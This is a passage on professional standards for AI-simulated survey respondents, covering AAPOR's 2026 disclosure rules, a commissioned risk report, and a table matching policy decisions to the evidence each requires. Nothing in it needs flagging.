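The clearest professional rules so far come from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), whose members include pollsters and survey researchers. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members amended in June, simulated people do not count as research participants, and researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data that AI created. These rules address cases like the Axios article on trust in doctors and nurses, whose findings involved no human respondents.

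When researchers release results to the public or a client, AAPOR also requires them to disclose how they generated simulated answers, how many human responses they collected, and at what steps people validated the AI's work. If they don't know how the AI's output was validated, they have to disclose that too.

In a report that AAPOR commissioned and published in May 2026, Rothschild and colleagues rate simulated answers as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They consider simulated answers least risky for pretesting a questionnaire, riskier for filling gaps in human data, and riskiest for replacing people altogether.

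Researchers have proposed four criteria for judging an AI system. Validity is whether it measures the right thing, and performance is how well it does so. Sensitivity is how much the results change with a different prompt or model, and reliability is whether the same setup gives the same result each time. They also warn against relying only on language models to evaluate other language models, and against assuming that success in one task will carry over to another.

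Both documents are about survey research, and the code binds only AAPOR's members. A ministry that simulates a benefit rule for its own use may not fall under either. It can still require the same disclosures in its contract with a simulation company.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

Disclosure lets others judge a simulation, but it doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. Rothschild and colleagues deliberately set no universal benchmarks, because the evidence needed depends on the task. For policy, it makes sense to require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, when people would gain more from cheating, and when the decision would be harder to reverse.

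| Decision | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Correct a confusing form | A dry run, with staff reviewing each problem it finds |
| Choose which messages or rules to test on people | Several models and wordings, with the analysis fixed in advance |
| Choose between messages that cost the same and are easy to change | The same, plus a small experiment with real people |
| Forecast compliance with a rule already in force | A random sample of people under that rule, with a statistical correction if the simulation adds anything |
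| Adopt a new rule that people can profit from breaking | A stress test, a search for abuse, a human experiment with real money, and a pilot with full checks on a random sample |
| Adopt a rule that is expensive to reverse | All of the above, a pilot long enough for people to learn the rule, continued monitoring, and exit terms agreed in advance |
| Decide which individuals to audit or refuse | Real records about those individuals; simulated people are unsuitable |
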